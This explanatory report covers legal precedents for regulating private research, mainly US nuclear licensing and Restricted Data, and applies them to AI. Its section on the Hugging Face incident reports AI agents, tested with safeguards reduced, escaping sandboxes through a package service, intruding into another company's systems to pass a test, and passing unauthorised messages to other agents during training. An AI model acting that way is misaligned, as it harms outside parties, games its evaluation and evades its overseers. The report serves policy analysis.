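# Precedents for regulating private research and development rather than finished products

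## What does it mean to regulate research rather than products?

Regulation of private research and development controls what companies and other private bodies may do in their own laboratories before they have anything to sell. It is uncommon. Most safety law applies when a product is sold or used, and leaves earlier work to the firm's discretion. A few regimes apply sooner: nuclear licensing, the registration of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and the rules on genetic engineering and on experiments with human and animal subjects.

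Artificial intelligence has revived interest in these regimes. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, examined nuclear technology, genetic engineering and other technologies because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for example, had suggested an international body like the one that oversees atomic energy. Vermeer found no perfect analogue for AI. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases.

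Rules for cars, drugs and anthrax show the difference between regulating products and regulating research. A manufacturer may not sell a car in the United States that fails federal safety standards, but no official has to approve the prototypes it crashes on its own test track. Drug rules are stricter, since the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve each drug before sale. But a chemist at a drug company can make and discard hundreds of compounds without asking the FDA for anything, and the agency's rules start to constrain the work only as a candidate drug moves towards patients. By contrast, a laboratory must register with the federal government before a microbiologist there can keep a virulent strain of anthrax, even if she never intends to sell anything. The car and drug rules mainly protect the people who will use the product, while the anthrax rule protects everyone whom the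 work itself might hurt.

### Five kinds of rule

A *licence* is permission that a laboratory must get before starting an activity and that the regulator can revoke. A US company needs one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a small nuclear reactor for experiments.

*Registration* is enrolment with a regulator. For a US company that experiments on rabbits, registering with the Department of Agriculture is close to a formality. But an anthrax laboratory's registration is effectively a licence, because the government vets the people and premises before granting it and can revoke it later.

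*Notification* means telling the regulator before work starts. A company in the European Union that opens a laboratory for genetically modified microbes must notify the national authority. The company can start without waiting for consent if the microbes pose little or no risk, but it needs written consent if they are dangerous.

A *funding condition* applies to an organization because it accepts public money. A university with grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, must follow the agency's guidelines on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources). A company that takes no such money can run the same experiment without accepting the condition.

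Under *delegated review*, the law requires a laboratory to get its research approved by a committee that the regulator does not staff. In the United States, a drug company needs approval from an institutional review board before testing a new compound on volunteers. The board's members may come from a hospital, a university or a commercial review firm.

These forms of regulation give a regulator different powers. Under a licensing system, it can refuse permission before the research begins. If laboratories must notify the regulator but don't need its consent, it learns about the work and has a chance to object. A funding condition binds a laboratory only while it wants the money. Under delegated review, a committee outside the regulator makes the first judgement, so much depends on who picks the committee and who checks its work.

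### Legal triggers

Each rule also needs a *legal trigger*, the fact that brings a laboratory under it. Examples include holding a listed pathogen, taking a federal grant, and asking the FDA to approve a drug. A rule does not apply to a laboratory that lacks its trigger, however dangerous the laboratory's work may be.

Legislators choose what triggers regulation to suit the industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, contrast drugs with banking. Drug rules apply to the individual product, which suits an industry where development is slow and changes little from year to year. A drug rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. Many financial rules apply instead to the institution, based on features such as its size, because a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe financial product into a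 risky one overnight. Research resembles banking in that the danger often lies in the organisation's day-to-day conduct. There may also be no finished product to examine.

### Why legislatures usually leave private research alone

Research is harder to regulate than products partly because nobody knows how it will turn out. An official can test a finished car, but an official reviewing a proposed experiment has only a plan to examine. The problem is especially serious in AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's capabilities are hardest to assess during training and may be indeterminate until training ends. They add that if a rule applied only once a developer had found a dangerous property in its model, the developer would have a reason not to look for one.

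Regulators also know less than the people they regulate. Researchers at the edge of a field are, almost by definition, the only ones who understand it. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that lawmakers and regulators are often generalists with little expertise in AI development and little time to acquire it. The public relies largely on the companies that build advanced AI to learn what it can do. But an official who knows too little to approve or refuse an experiment may have more need to be told about it, which supports requiring notification but hardly supports requiring a licence.

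Another objection to regulating research is that it limits free inquiry. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that scientific research shall be free of constraint. The practical argument is that people try fewer things when they must ask permission. Some opponents of rules on AI models want the law to address uses instead, so that developers stay free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour neither approach as the main one, warn that rules on how a technology is used fix today's assumptions in law and can outlaw good ideas by accident. They are discussing business and consumer uses, but the warning applies at least as strongly to rules on experiments, many of which are meant to overturn assumptions.

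The argument for freedom of research is strongest for thought and publication. It is weaker for experiments that put other people at risk, which is where the usual exceptions begin.

### Three grounds for an exception

Research may do harm before any product reaches a customer. A reactor used only for experiments can still release radiation over a town. Product law does little to help the residents, because they have not bought a product.

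A second ground for regulating research is that what a laboratory makes or holds may be stolen or escape. A pathogen can leave the building by infecting a worker, or a thief can take it. Possessing it is dangerous whatever the owner intends, so a rule that applies only at the point of sale comes too late. How well a rule on possession works depends partly on what has to be guarded. Vermeer concludes that effective governance has concentrated on physical assets, such as fissile material, and that nonphysical ones are far harder to govern. An AI model is hard to guard because it is a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original.

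The remaining ground for regulating research is that it uses people or animals as subjects. A volunteer in a drug trial bears the trial's risks even if the drug never goes on sale, and a laboratory animal cannot consent. Ordinary model training has no obvious counterpart, so the argument for treating AI research as an exception rests on harm before release and on theft or escape.

### What a training run is

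A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or develops it further, before anyone outside the company uses it. It starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers, the model's weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a collection that covers much of the internet, and the computer adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In the second stage, post-training, the developer modifies the model's behaviour, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Some of those tasks involve running code and using software tools, so a model can act on real computers during training. Developers measure a run's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan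 estimate that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce and that five to ten US firms make them.

A rule on training would need its own trigger, which is difficult to choose. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, set the line at 10^26 operations of training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that compute is a poor proxy for danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen below the line. A statute would also have to specify what counts toward the total, since training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and developers also use compute to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose instead covering any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on this kind of research. A spending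 test is easier for a generalist official to apply, and it brings in the company's other activities, including how it guards its secrets, but it would miss a low-budget project with dangerous results.

### The Hugging Face incident

Some of the harms that people fear from AI could happen without a public release. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, and another that guards an important algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it. AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*) that companies had in many cases not deployed safeguards on their internal use of models.

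A real case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse to do so. The agents (models that pursue a task on their own, running code as they go) worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the service that supplied them with software packages. Starting on 11 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI connected it to its own test.

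The damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with public models. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) stated it had never intended to release. A rule triggered by release would never have applied to it, even though an experiment with it injured an outside company. The case is therefore a fairly clear example of harm before release, which matters to those who want the law to cover research. It is a less clear example of escape. The agents acted outside the laboratory, but OpenAI could stop the test runs and deactivate the prototype once it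 understood what was happening, which nobody can do with a leaked pathogen.

Olson wrote in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face* that OpenAI probably should not build systems with advanced hacking abilities if it cannot contain them. Marcus called for a slowdown or a pause in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, though he cautioned that the test had disabled guardrails that might have prevented the attack.

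Starting from that caution, one can read the incident as a security failure that calls for security rules rather than a requirement to get permission for research. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a newsletter article, quotes the security researcher Dan Guido, who described "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The article criticizes the laws and commitments proposed after the incident, such as a duty of care and outside audits, for not covering how to design sandboxes, repair vulnerable infrastructure or test dangerous capabilities. Rules on those matters could be quite specific, and a company that followed them could run any experiment it liked, including tests with reduced safeguards, which show how much a model can do at its worst.

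This reading is right about the sandbox but leaves out part of the cause. According to OpenAI's August account, the trouble began during training. On 12 May, two months before the intrusion, an agent in a training run left a message for other agents in the package service. Unauthorised communication between agents became more frequent during a run that contributed to the prototype. One internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the staff who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what it meant. A more secure sandbox would have helped, but so would changing how the company trained the model and who was told about the warning signs. A rule could require both without making anyone apply for a licence.

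The main difference between a security rule and a research licence is when somebody checks. If the check comes after the event, the remedy is a penalty or a lawsuit. California's attorney general, for example, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the intrusion. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to put proper safeguards and oversight in place during testing, and that its agents were involved in at least 80 other cyber incidents (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). If an official must instead approve the containment before a run may start, the company needs permission to do that research, even though the official judges only its security.

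## What must a private company obtain before it can run a research reactor?

To run a research reactor in the US, a private company needs a construction permit and then an operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), along with authority to hold the fuel. Since 1954, US nuclear law has required private companies to get permission for some of their research. Since 2025, some companies have been able to get authorisation for their test reactors from the Department of Energy instead of the NRC.

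### From government monopoly to private licences

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 all but ruled out private reactors. It gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's fissionable material and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. Companies worked on reactors mainly as government contractors.

Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 so that private firms could own and run reactors under licences from the Commission. The government still owned all enriched uranium for another ten years, so a company could own a reactor but not its fuel. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) draws a lesson for AI policy from the 1954 Act, which it credits with letting a private industry grow safely under a single federal regulator. It omits the fact that the Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Congress broke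 up the Commission in 1974, partly because of that conflict. Licensing went to the new NRC, and the research programmes went to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

### Possessing material and building a reactor

A private laboratory can come under the NRC's rules in two ways. One is by possessing nuclear material, which the regulations divide by substance. Part 30 covers byproduct material, mainly radioactive isotopes from reactors and accelerators. Part 40 covers source material, which is thorium and unenriched uranium. Part 70 covers special nuclear material, which is plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Most states have taken over licensing for the first two and for small amounts of the third, so a company that only uses isotopes may never deal with the NRC.

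A company also needs a licence under Part 50 to build or operate a reactor. Section 101 of the Act (U.S. Code, 2015) makes it unlawful to manufacture, possess or use a "utilization facility" without a licence, and a 1956 rule puts every reactor in that category, however small. The NRC licenses research reactors with a power as low as a tenth of a watt, according to its *Backgrounder on Research and Test Reactors*.

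A research reactor sets off both triggers, because its core contains special nuclear material. The operating licence normally covers both, so the company does not have to collect a separate permission for each substance. But the reactor rule applies earlier. A company needs its construction permit before it builds, when there may be no nuclear material on the site at all. (The Act also restricts nuclear secrets and uranium enrichment, whether or not a company has a reactor.)

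### One company's reactor, from application to inspection

Dow Chemical has held a licence for a reactor at Midland, Michigan, since 3 July 1967. The NRC's *Operating Nuclear Research and Test Reactors* gives its power as 300 kilowatts, about one ten-thousandth of the heat output of a typical commercial power reactor. It is a TRIGA, a common research design with hydrogen in its fuel that slows the neutrons. As the fuel heats up, the hydrogen slows them less effectively, and the chain reaction weakens without anyone intervening. Dow uses the neutrons mainly to detect traces of elements in samples.

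A company that wanted to build such a reactor today would start with an application. *Regulatory Guidance*, from the industry group TRTR, lists NUREG-1537, the NRC document that sets out what to submit, and technical standards on subjects such as quality assurance and operator training. The central document in the application is the safety analysis report, in which the company describes the site and the design, analyses possible accidents (such as a loss of cooling water, a sudden surge in power or the failure of an experiment inside the core) and estimates the radiation dose that workers and neighbours would receive.

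If the NRC's reviewers accept the preliminary analysis, the agency issues a construction permit. The company can leave some design details open at this stage, but must settle them in a final safety analysis before it gets an operating licence. The reactor developer Kairos Power was between these two steps in August 2025, when the NRC's *Locations of Nonpower Production and Utilization Facilities* showed a construction permit for Hermes, the company's test reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

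The reactor's operators also need licences. Each must pass the NRC's written examination and hands-on test. The licence lasts six years and is valid only for that reactor, so an operator who moves to another research reactor has to train and pass again.

An operating licence lets the company try new experiments without seeking approval for each one, provided they stay within the licence's technical specifications and could not cause accidents beyond those already analysed. The specifications limit things like power and the materials that may go into the core. The company must ask the NRC to amend the licence if it wants to go beyond these bounds. NRC inspectors look at particular experiments after the licence is issued.

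An inspection also covers staffing, maintenance, fuel handling, radiation protection, security and the company's records of its nuclear material. The NRC completes this programme every year for reactors of two megawatts or more and every two years for smaller ones, including Dow's.

### How a company can lose its permission

The NRC can revoke a licence if the company lied in its application, broke the licence's terms or violated the regulations. It can also act on new information that would have led it to refuse the licence. In October 1977, for example, the NRC ordered General Electric to shut down a large test reactor at Vallecitos, the company's nuclear research site in California, after geologists reported signs of a fault nearby. General Electric had broken no rule, and it never restarted the reactor.

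A change of owner can make a company ineligible for a licence. Section 104 of the Atomic Energy Act bars the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from licensing a company that it believes to be under foreign control. In 2013 the NRC refused for this reason to renew the licence of Aerotest, a small company with a 250-kilowatt reactor in San Ramon, California, which by then belonged to the car-safety manufacturer Autoliv. Congress has since relaxed the bar for owners from most allied countries.

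General Electric and Aerotest needed a valid licence to keep operating, so the NRC could stop them with an order or a refusal, without waiting for an accident.

### How many private reactors there are

In August 2025 the NRC listed 29 research and test reactors, and Dow's was the only one that belonged to a company. Three others belong to private non-profit institutions: the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Reed College and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The rest belong to public universities and government bodies. (The agency's backgrounder puts the total at 31, but names only 29.)

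The NRC's list of operating research reactors used to include more company reactors. A 2022 edition of its *Operating Nuclear Research and Test Reactors* still included Aerotest and a 100-kilowatt reactor at Vallecitos, but neither is still listed. General Electric had run the Vallecitos reactor under an October 1957 licence, and it later passed to the company's joint venture with Hitachi. The field has also shrunk overall, with about 80 research and test reactors decommissioned since 1958.

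Few companies run research reactors, but this could reflect low demand rather than the burden of licensing. Few companies need neutrons every day, and one that needs them occasionally can pay a university for time on its reactor. Dow has kept its licence for almost sixty years, which suggests that the rules are bearable for a firm with a steady use for a reactor. The small number of company reactors also limits what the precedent can teach. The NRC has shown that it can supervise a few dozen reactors of mostly familiar design, nearly all of them in universities and government laboratories, but it has little experience supervising companies that are competing to build new kinds.

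### Section 104 and the duty to regulate lightly

Congress worried from the start that licensing would hinder research. Section 104(c) of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, directs the NRC to regulate research reactors only as much as it must to protect national security and public health and safety, and in a way that "will permit the conduct of widespread and diverse research and development". The agency's licensing rules have included a matching standard since January 1956, according to the eCFR's *Additional standards for class 104 licenses*.

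Under this duty, the NRC may not impose burdens that safety and security do not require. The duty does not let the NRC accept a more dangerous reactor because it is used for research. The minimum is whatever "the Commission finds" it to be, so a company that thought a rule excessive would probably struggle to persuade a court.

The rules for research reactors are lighter than those for power plants, especially on inspection and emergency planning. The NRC stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants, whereas Dow can expect a full inspection programme every second year. The emergency planning zone extends about ten miles around a large power plant, but often only to the walls of the room for a research reactor. Security rules also vary with the amount of material on site and how attractive it would be to a thief, although the NRC tightened them for all research reactors after the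 attacks of September 2001, adding more staff screening and searches of vehicles and packages. The rules are lighter because research reactors are less hazardous. The largest ones under NRC licence produce 20 megawatts of heat, against about 3,000 for a commercial plant, and hold far less radioactive material.

A lighter regime for research needs a test of what counts as research, or power companies would try to qualify for it. Congress chose a financial test. A 2019 amendment allowed a research licensee to sell services and energy as long as these sales covered no more than 75 per cent of the reactor's annual costs, and energy sales alone no more than 50 per cent. Income from research and teaching did not count towards the limit. The aim was to attract private investment in research reactors without allowing power stations to be licensed as research reactors.

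### The suit over small reactors

In December 2024 Texas, Utah and Last Energy, a company developing a 20-megawatt power reactor, sued the NRC in federal court in Tyler, Texas. They wanted the court to strike down the 1956 rule that every reactor needs a licence. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Nuclear Startup Suing The NRC Is Asking For A Permit* (2026), Louisiana, Florida, Arizona's legislature and two reactor companies, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, had joined the suit by April 2025. The case was about commercial power, but the same rule covers research reactors, most of which are much smaller than Last Energy's.

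The plaintiffs' argument depends on the Act's definition of a utilization facility, which refers to equipment that can use special nuclear material in quantities significant for national security, or in a way that affects public health and safety. They argued that a small enough reactor does neither, and that Congress would not have included those conditions if it had meant to cover every reactor. Florida's attorney general and Last Energy made a similar argument in a petition to the NRC. According to The State AG Report's *FL AG Energized About Reducing Regulatory Burdens On Nuclear Reactors*, the petition claimed that the company's design would isolate its radioactive hazards so well that radiation would remain indistinguishable from natural background levels.

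One good reply is that the Act lets the Commission determine by rule which equipment qualifies, and a rule can cover a whole class of machines. A second, practical one is that somebody has to check the claim that a reactor is harmless, and licensing consists mostly of that check. If each company could decide for itself that its design fell outside the law, the NRC might hear of a mistake only after an accident. The plaintiffs' position would be easier to defend with a simple cut-off, such as a power level below which no plausible accident could hurt a neighbour. A company could then tell whether it needed a licence without relying on its own safety analysis.

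No court decided the question. The NRC asked for the case to be dismissed and then agreed to a pause, which continued while the Trump administration ordered the agency to rewrite its rules. The states filed to withdraw, and on 20 October 2026 Last Energy applied to the NRC for a permit to construct a reactor project in Texas. The remaining companies settled on 1 December. secwatch.observer's *Deep Fission, Last Energy, Valar settle NRC lawsuit* (2026), an automated summary of Deep Fission's securities filing, reports that the settlement ended the case with prejudice, so the companies cannot bring the same claims again. In return, the NRC gave Deep Fission a letter promising to engage in good faith on a licensing pathway. No court can enforce that promise, and the NRC did not concede that the claims had merit.

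The suit therefore left the 1956 rule in place, but the proposed overhaul of reactor licensing described in Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* may eliminate it. The companies kept their right to contest the pending rulemaking.

### The Department of Energy's pilot

By then Valar and Deep Fission had less need to win, because they had found another way to test their reactors. An executive order of May 2025 directed the Department of Energy to approve at least three test reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of all three reaching criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects from 10 companies, which agreed to pay their own costs.

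The legal basis is the department's power to authorise reactors for research, development and demonstration, as The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo’s Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations* explains, while new commercial designs go to the NRC. The boundary between the two is unclear, because the 1974 law that created the NRC also gave it authority over demonstration reactors meant to show that a design suits commercial use. Several companies in the pilot clearly intend to sell what they are testing. Valar's chief executive, for example, hopes to sell power on a trial basis in 2027, according to AP's *Energy Department says advanced nuclear reactor first to reach critical milestone* (2026).

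A company in the pilot must still pass five gates before it starts, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026): a partnership agreement, a safety design agreement, a preliminary safety analysis, a final safety analysis and a readiness review. These steps resemble the NRC's but can go quickly. Valar received approval of its preliminary analysis in February 2026 and of its final one on 23 April, as POWER Magazine's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* reports, and its reactor went critical eight weeks later. People who live near a proposed reactor can ask for a hearing on an NRC licence, but they have no such right under the department's process.

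Four reactors met the July deadline, as the Department of Energy (2026) announced, and a fifth followed in August.

| Reactor | Company | Site | First criticality, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah | 18 June |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July |
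| Groves-1 | Oklo | Near Lockhart, Texas | 5 August |

Unity was part of a successor programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. Some counts for the year reach seven because they include two experiments at a federal site in Nevada, one by Los Alamos National Laboratory and one by Westinghouse. The original order sought reactors outside the national laboratories, but only Ward 250 and Groves-1 are outside them. Last Energy missed the deadline. The department approved the company's final safety analysis in October, and World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026) reported that only the readiness review remained.

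The pilot has shown that a government body can authorise a new private reactor in months. It provides much less evidence about safety because the first tests ran at or near zero power, when a reactor gives off almost no heat and builds up very little of the radioactive material that makes an accident dangerous. Tests at higher power are only starting. Valar has begun to raise Ward 250's power, and in November Oklo (2026) announced that the department had cleared Groves-1 for unrestricted operation. Antares has dismantled Mark-0 to make way for a successor that it plans to run at full power for six months in 2027.

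The department's judgements may also carry over into commercial licensing, because an NRC rule completed in October 2026 lets companies applying for a commercial licence reuse test data and analysis from the department's projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists and two state energy bodies were among the sceptics, and that opponents feared the rule would bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC answered that it would still review every application independently and that its safety requirements had not changed. But one of its commissioners, Bradley Crowell, told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior staff and that interns and fellows would replace them.

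## Can a private company develop secret nuclear technology on its own?

A private company in the United States can develop new nuclear technology with its own money and staff, but the results may be legally secret from the moment they exist. The Atomic Energy Act controls knowledge as well as the materials and machines covered by reactor licences. Its controls on knowledge depend on the subject of the research, so they can apply to a page of calculations before the company has bought any uranium or built anything.

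### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only if the government declassifies it. Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a reference work from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, contrasts Restricted Data with other national security secrets, which become classified only when an official decides they should be. A result that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret without any such decision, so lawyers and officials call it "born classified".

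The definition does not mention who did the research or who paid for it. It is less clear whether Congress meant it to cover purely private work. Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, traced the question in a study printed with the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). In 1947 the attorney general told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that Congress had apparently intended to cover all atomic research, whoever sponsored it. The attorney general admitted that there was room for doubt and suggested a clarifying amendment, but Congress never passed one.

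The Act forbids passing Restricted Data to anyone not authorised to receive it, but it does not forbid discovering it. A lone inventor could comply by keeping quiet, but a company's engineers have to talk to one another, and to suppliers and investors. The ban on communication therefore comes close to banning unsupervised research by companies.

Under Department of Energy regulations issued in 1998, only the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary can determine that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing.

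### Permits, clearances and penalties

A company that wants to use the government's secret data needs an access permit. The Atomic Energy Commission introduced these permits in 1955, when it wanted private industry to develop power reactors. They cover Restricted Data on civil uses of atomic energy. To get one, a company must need the data for its business. The current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), include procedures for suspending and revoking a permit.

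Employees who handle the data need personal security clearances. When the AEC set up the system, an L clearance gave access only to information marked Confidential, and anything more sensitive required a Q clearance. The company also needs a facility clearance. To get one, it must show that it can protect secrets on its premises and that its owners do not pose a security risk. Foreign ownership makes the clearance harder to get but does not rule it out.

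Penalties for disclosure depend on intent. Someone who passes on Restricted Data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. If they only had reason to believe it would have that effect, the maximum is ten years. People who have worked for the government, its contractors or its licensees can be fined for knowingly giving the data to an unauthorised person, whatever their motive. The maximum fine in 1980 was only $2,500. The government can also ask a court for an injunction to prevent disclosure.

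### Private research on centrifuges

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, so that the heavier atoms drift outwards and leave a higher share of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels reactors and some bombs, near the centre. In 1960 several American companies asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) about developing centrifuges. The AEC could not easily refuse, because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research and US policy was to win foreign markets for nuclear technology.

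But a centrifuge plant could be small and easy to hide. Union Carbide, an AEC contractor, concluded in a report that it would "not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant (National Security Archive, *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, 2012).

The AEC responded in April 1961 by requiring access permits for centrifuge research. The rule applied "irrespective of whether" a company wanted any of the AEC's data, so a company needed a permit even for work based entirely on its own ideas. AEC staff also wanted each company to share its technical data and to let the government use its inventions in return for a royalty.

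By 1964 the AEC's own contractors were far ahead of the companies, and the agency proposed to cut off the companies' access to its centrifuge data. It also drafted a rule, Part 26, for private nuclear research that had no connection with the government. The rule would have let a company continue its own work but required a permit to share the results.

Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted in 1965 that the AEC had the power to issue such a rule. He admitted that the Act's definition of Restricted Data, read alone, could include private work, but argued that the section on controlling the data only stated a policy and granted no power, and that other sections dealt with people with a contract, licence or other tie to the AEC. If Congress had wanted to take the drastic step of controlling private research, he would have expected it to do so explicitly. Franklin Parks, an AEC lawyer,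 replied that Congress had written the Act when the country was desperate to protect the secret of the bomb, and that its sections made sense only when read together. Hewlett thought this history made the AEC's case look better but did not strictly refute Barrett.

The Justice Department eventually accepted the draft on condition that the AEC remove its references to criminal penalties. When the AEC published it for comment in 1967, the New York City Bar Association and the American Civil Liberties Union objected that it would violate freedom of speech. The AEC shelved the draft two years later.

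Private centrifuge research had already ended. In 1967 the AEC asked the four companies with permits for this work to stop, and all of them complied, according to Quist. The agency never had to prove in court that it had the authority to stop them. Its staff had earlier rejected a ban on sharing private centrifuge data because it would raise "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking property without compensation. Asking the companies to stop avoided that question, and companies that hoped for other AEC business probably had little reason to refuse.

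### KMS Fusion

In late 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan research company, consulted the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) about producing energy from nuclear fusion. Its founder, Keeve Siegel, and the physicist Keith Brueckner, who had worked on nuclear weapons, hoped to fire powerful lasers at tiny pellets of fuel until the atoms in them fused. A hydrogen bomb also compresses and heats fusion fuel, so the research might help someone design one. In an oral history for the American Institute of Physics, Brueckner recalled going to AEC headquarters to see the director of classification once Siegel realised what they were seeing.

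Research on heating fuel with focused beams was already partly secret. A bulletin from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, 1969) left researchers free to heat an isolated, uniform lump of matter with a focused beam, but it classified work that used the inertia of surrounding material to squeeze or confine the hot fuel. A company could therefore start with unclassified physics and end up producing Restricted Data as it improved its method.

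The AEC dealt with KMS through a no-cost contract, under which the government paid nothing but gained a legal basis for controlling what the company disclosed. This avoided the dispute over Part 26, because KMS had agreed to the controls. AEC lawyers had advised against using such contracts as a general policy because they thought it "very unorthodox" to govern by negotiation and worried that companies would be treated unequally.

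KMS was still able to do experiments under the controls. LastTechAge's *KMS Fusion* (2015), a post on a personal blog, credits the company with building the largest infrared laser of its day by 1973 and publishing the first evidence of laser-driven fusion in 1974. It adds that Brueckner could publish details of his method only after the government let John Nuckolls, a scientist at its Livermore laboratory, publish his own. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Inverse that Brueckner's patent filings led the government to declassify Nuckolls's earliest work.

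KMS Fusion, the subsidiary that did the work, eventually collapsed after achieving much less than Brueckner had promised. Secrecy may have made it harder to attract investors and collaborators, but the difficulty of the physics could explain the failure by itself. Until 2022, no laser-fusion experiment released more energy than its lasers delivered to the target.

### Laser enrichment

Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) has faced controls on both its knowledge and its materials. Its SILEX process came from the Australian company Silex Systems. Lasers excite only the molecules that contain uranium-235, which can then be separated from the rest. On 26 June 2001, the US secretary of energy determined that some privately generated information about SILEX was Restricted Data.

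This was the first such determination under the 1998 regulations, but apparently not the first time the government had classified private nuclear research. The Federation of American Scientists had called the case unique, but issued a correction after the head of the Department of Energy's classification office mentioned another case involving laser enrichment, and one of his predecessors mentioned KMS. Both were speaking from memory, so there may be other cases the public does not know about.

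GLE also needed permission to experiment with uranium, because a successful test produces special nuclear material. In 2008 the NRC authorised a test loop, a small-scale version of the process, at a nuclear fuel factory in Wilmington, North Carolina. Fakti's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant* notes that this authorisation covered research and development. GLE needed a separate licence for a commercial plant, which it obtained for Wilmington in 2012, but it never built the plant.

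In 2010, while the NRC was considering that application, the American Physical Society, the main US association of physicists, petitioned the agency for a rule requiring every company that applied to build an enrichment plant to assess whether its technology would help nuclear weapons spread. Arms control groups, including FAS, thought SILEX posed a special risk. According to studies mentioned in WKMS's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff recommend license for Global Laser Enrichment’s Paducah site* (2026), laser methods may need less space and power than centrifuges, which would make a secret plant harder to detect.

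The NRC refused the petition in 2013. It considered a separate assessment unnecessary because its rules on physical security, classified information and accounting for nuclear material already addressed proliferation. Those rules protect a plant against thieves and spies but do not address the risk of imitation, which also worried the physicists. Other countries would learn from a working plant that laser enrichment was worth pursuing, even if every technical detail stayed secret. But an applicant might have struggled to assess this risk, because it depends on foreign weapons programmes that a company knows little about.

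GLE later moved its plans to Paducah, Kentucky, where the Department of Energy stores depleted uranium from an old enrichment plant. The NRC accepted GLE's application in August 2025 and granted a licence on 30 November 2026, two months ahead of schedule, according to WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026). A local environmental group and several residents had sued over the environmental review, but the case was dismissed. The licence lets GLE enrich uranium to at most 8 per cent uranium-235, far below the level normally used in weapons. GLE hopes to start production by the end of 2030 but has not yet made a final decision to invest.

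### United States v. Progressive

The main court test of Restricted Data in private hands arose in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine based in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had read published material and questioned government scientists, but had no access to secret documents.

The government asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data even if Morland had worked some of it out himself. The magazine replied that the Act was unconstitutional because it banned too much speech and gave no fair notice of what was secret. On 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction. He rejected the claims that the Act was vague or too broad, but did not directly address whether private ideas could be born classified.

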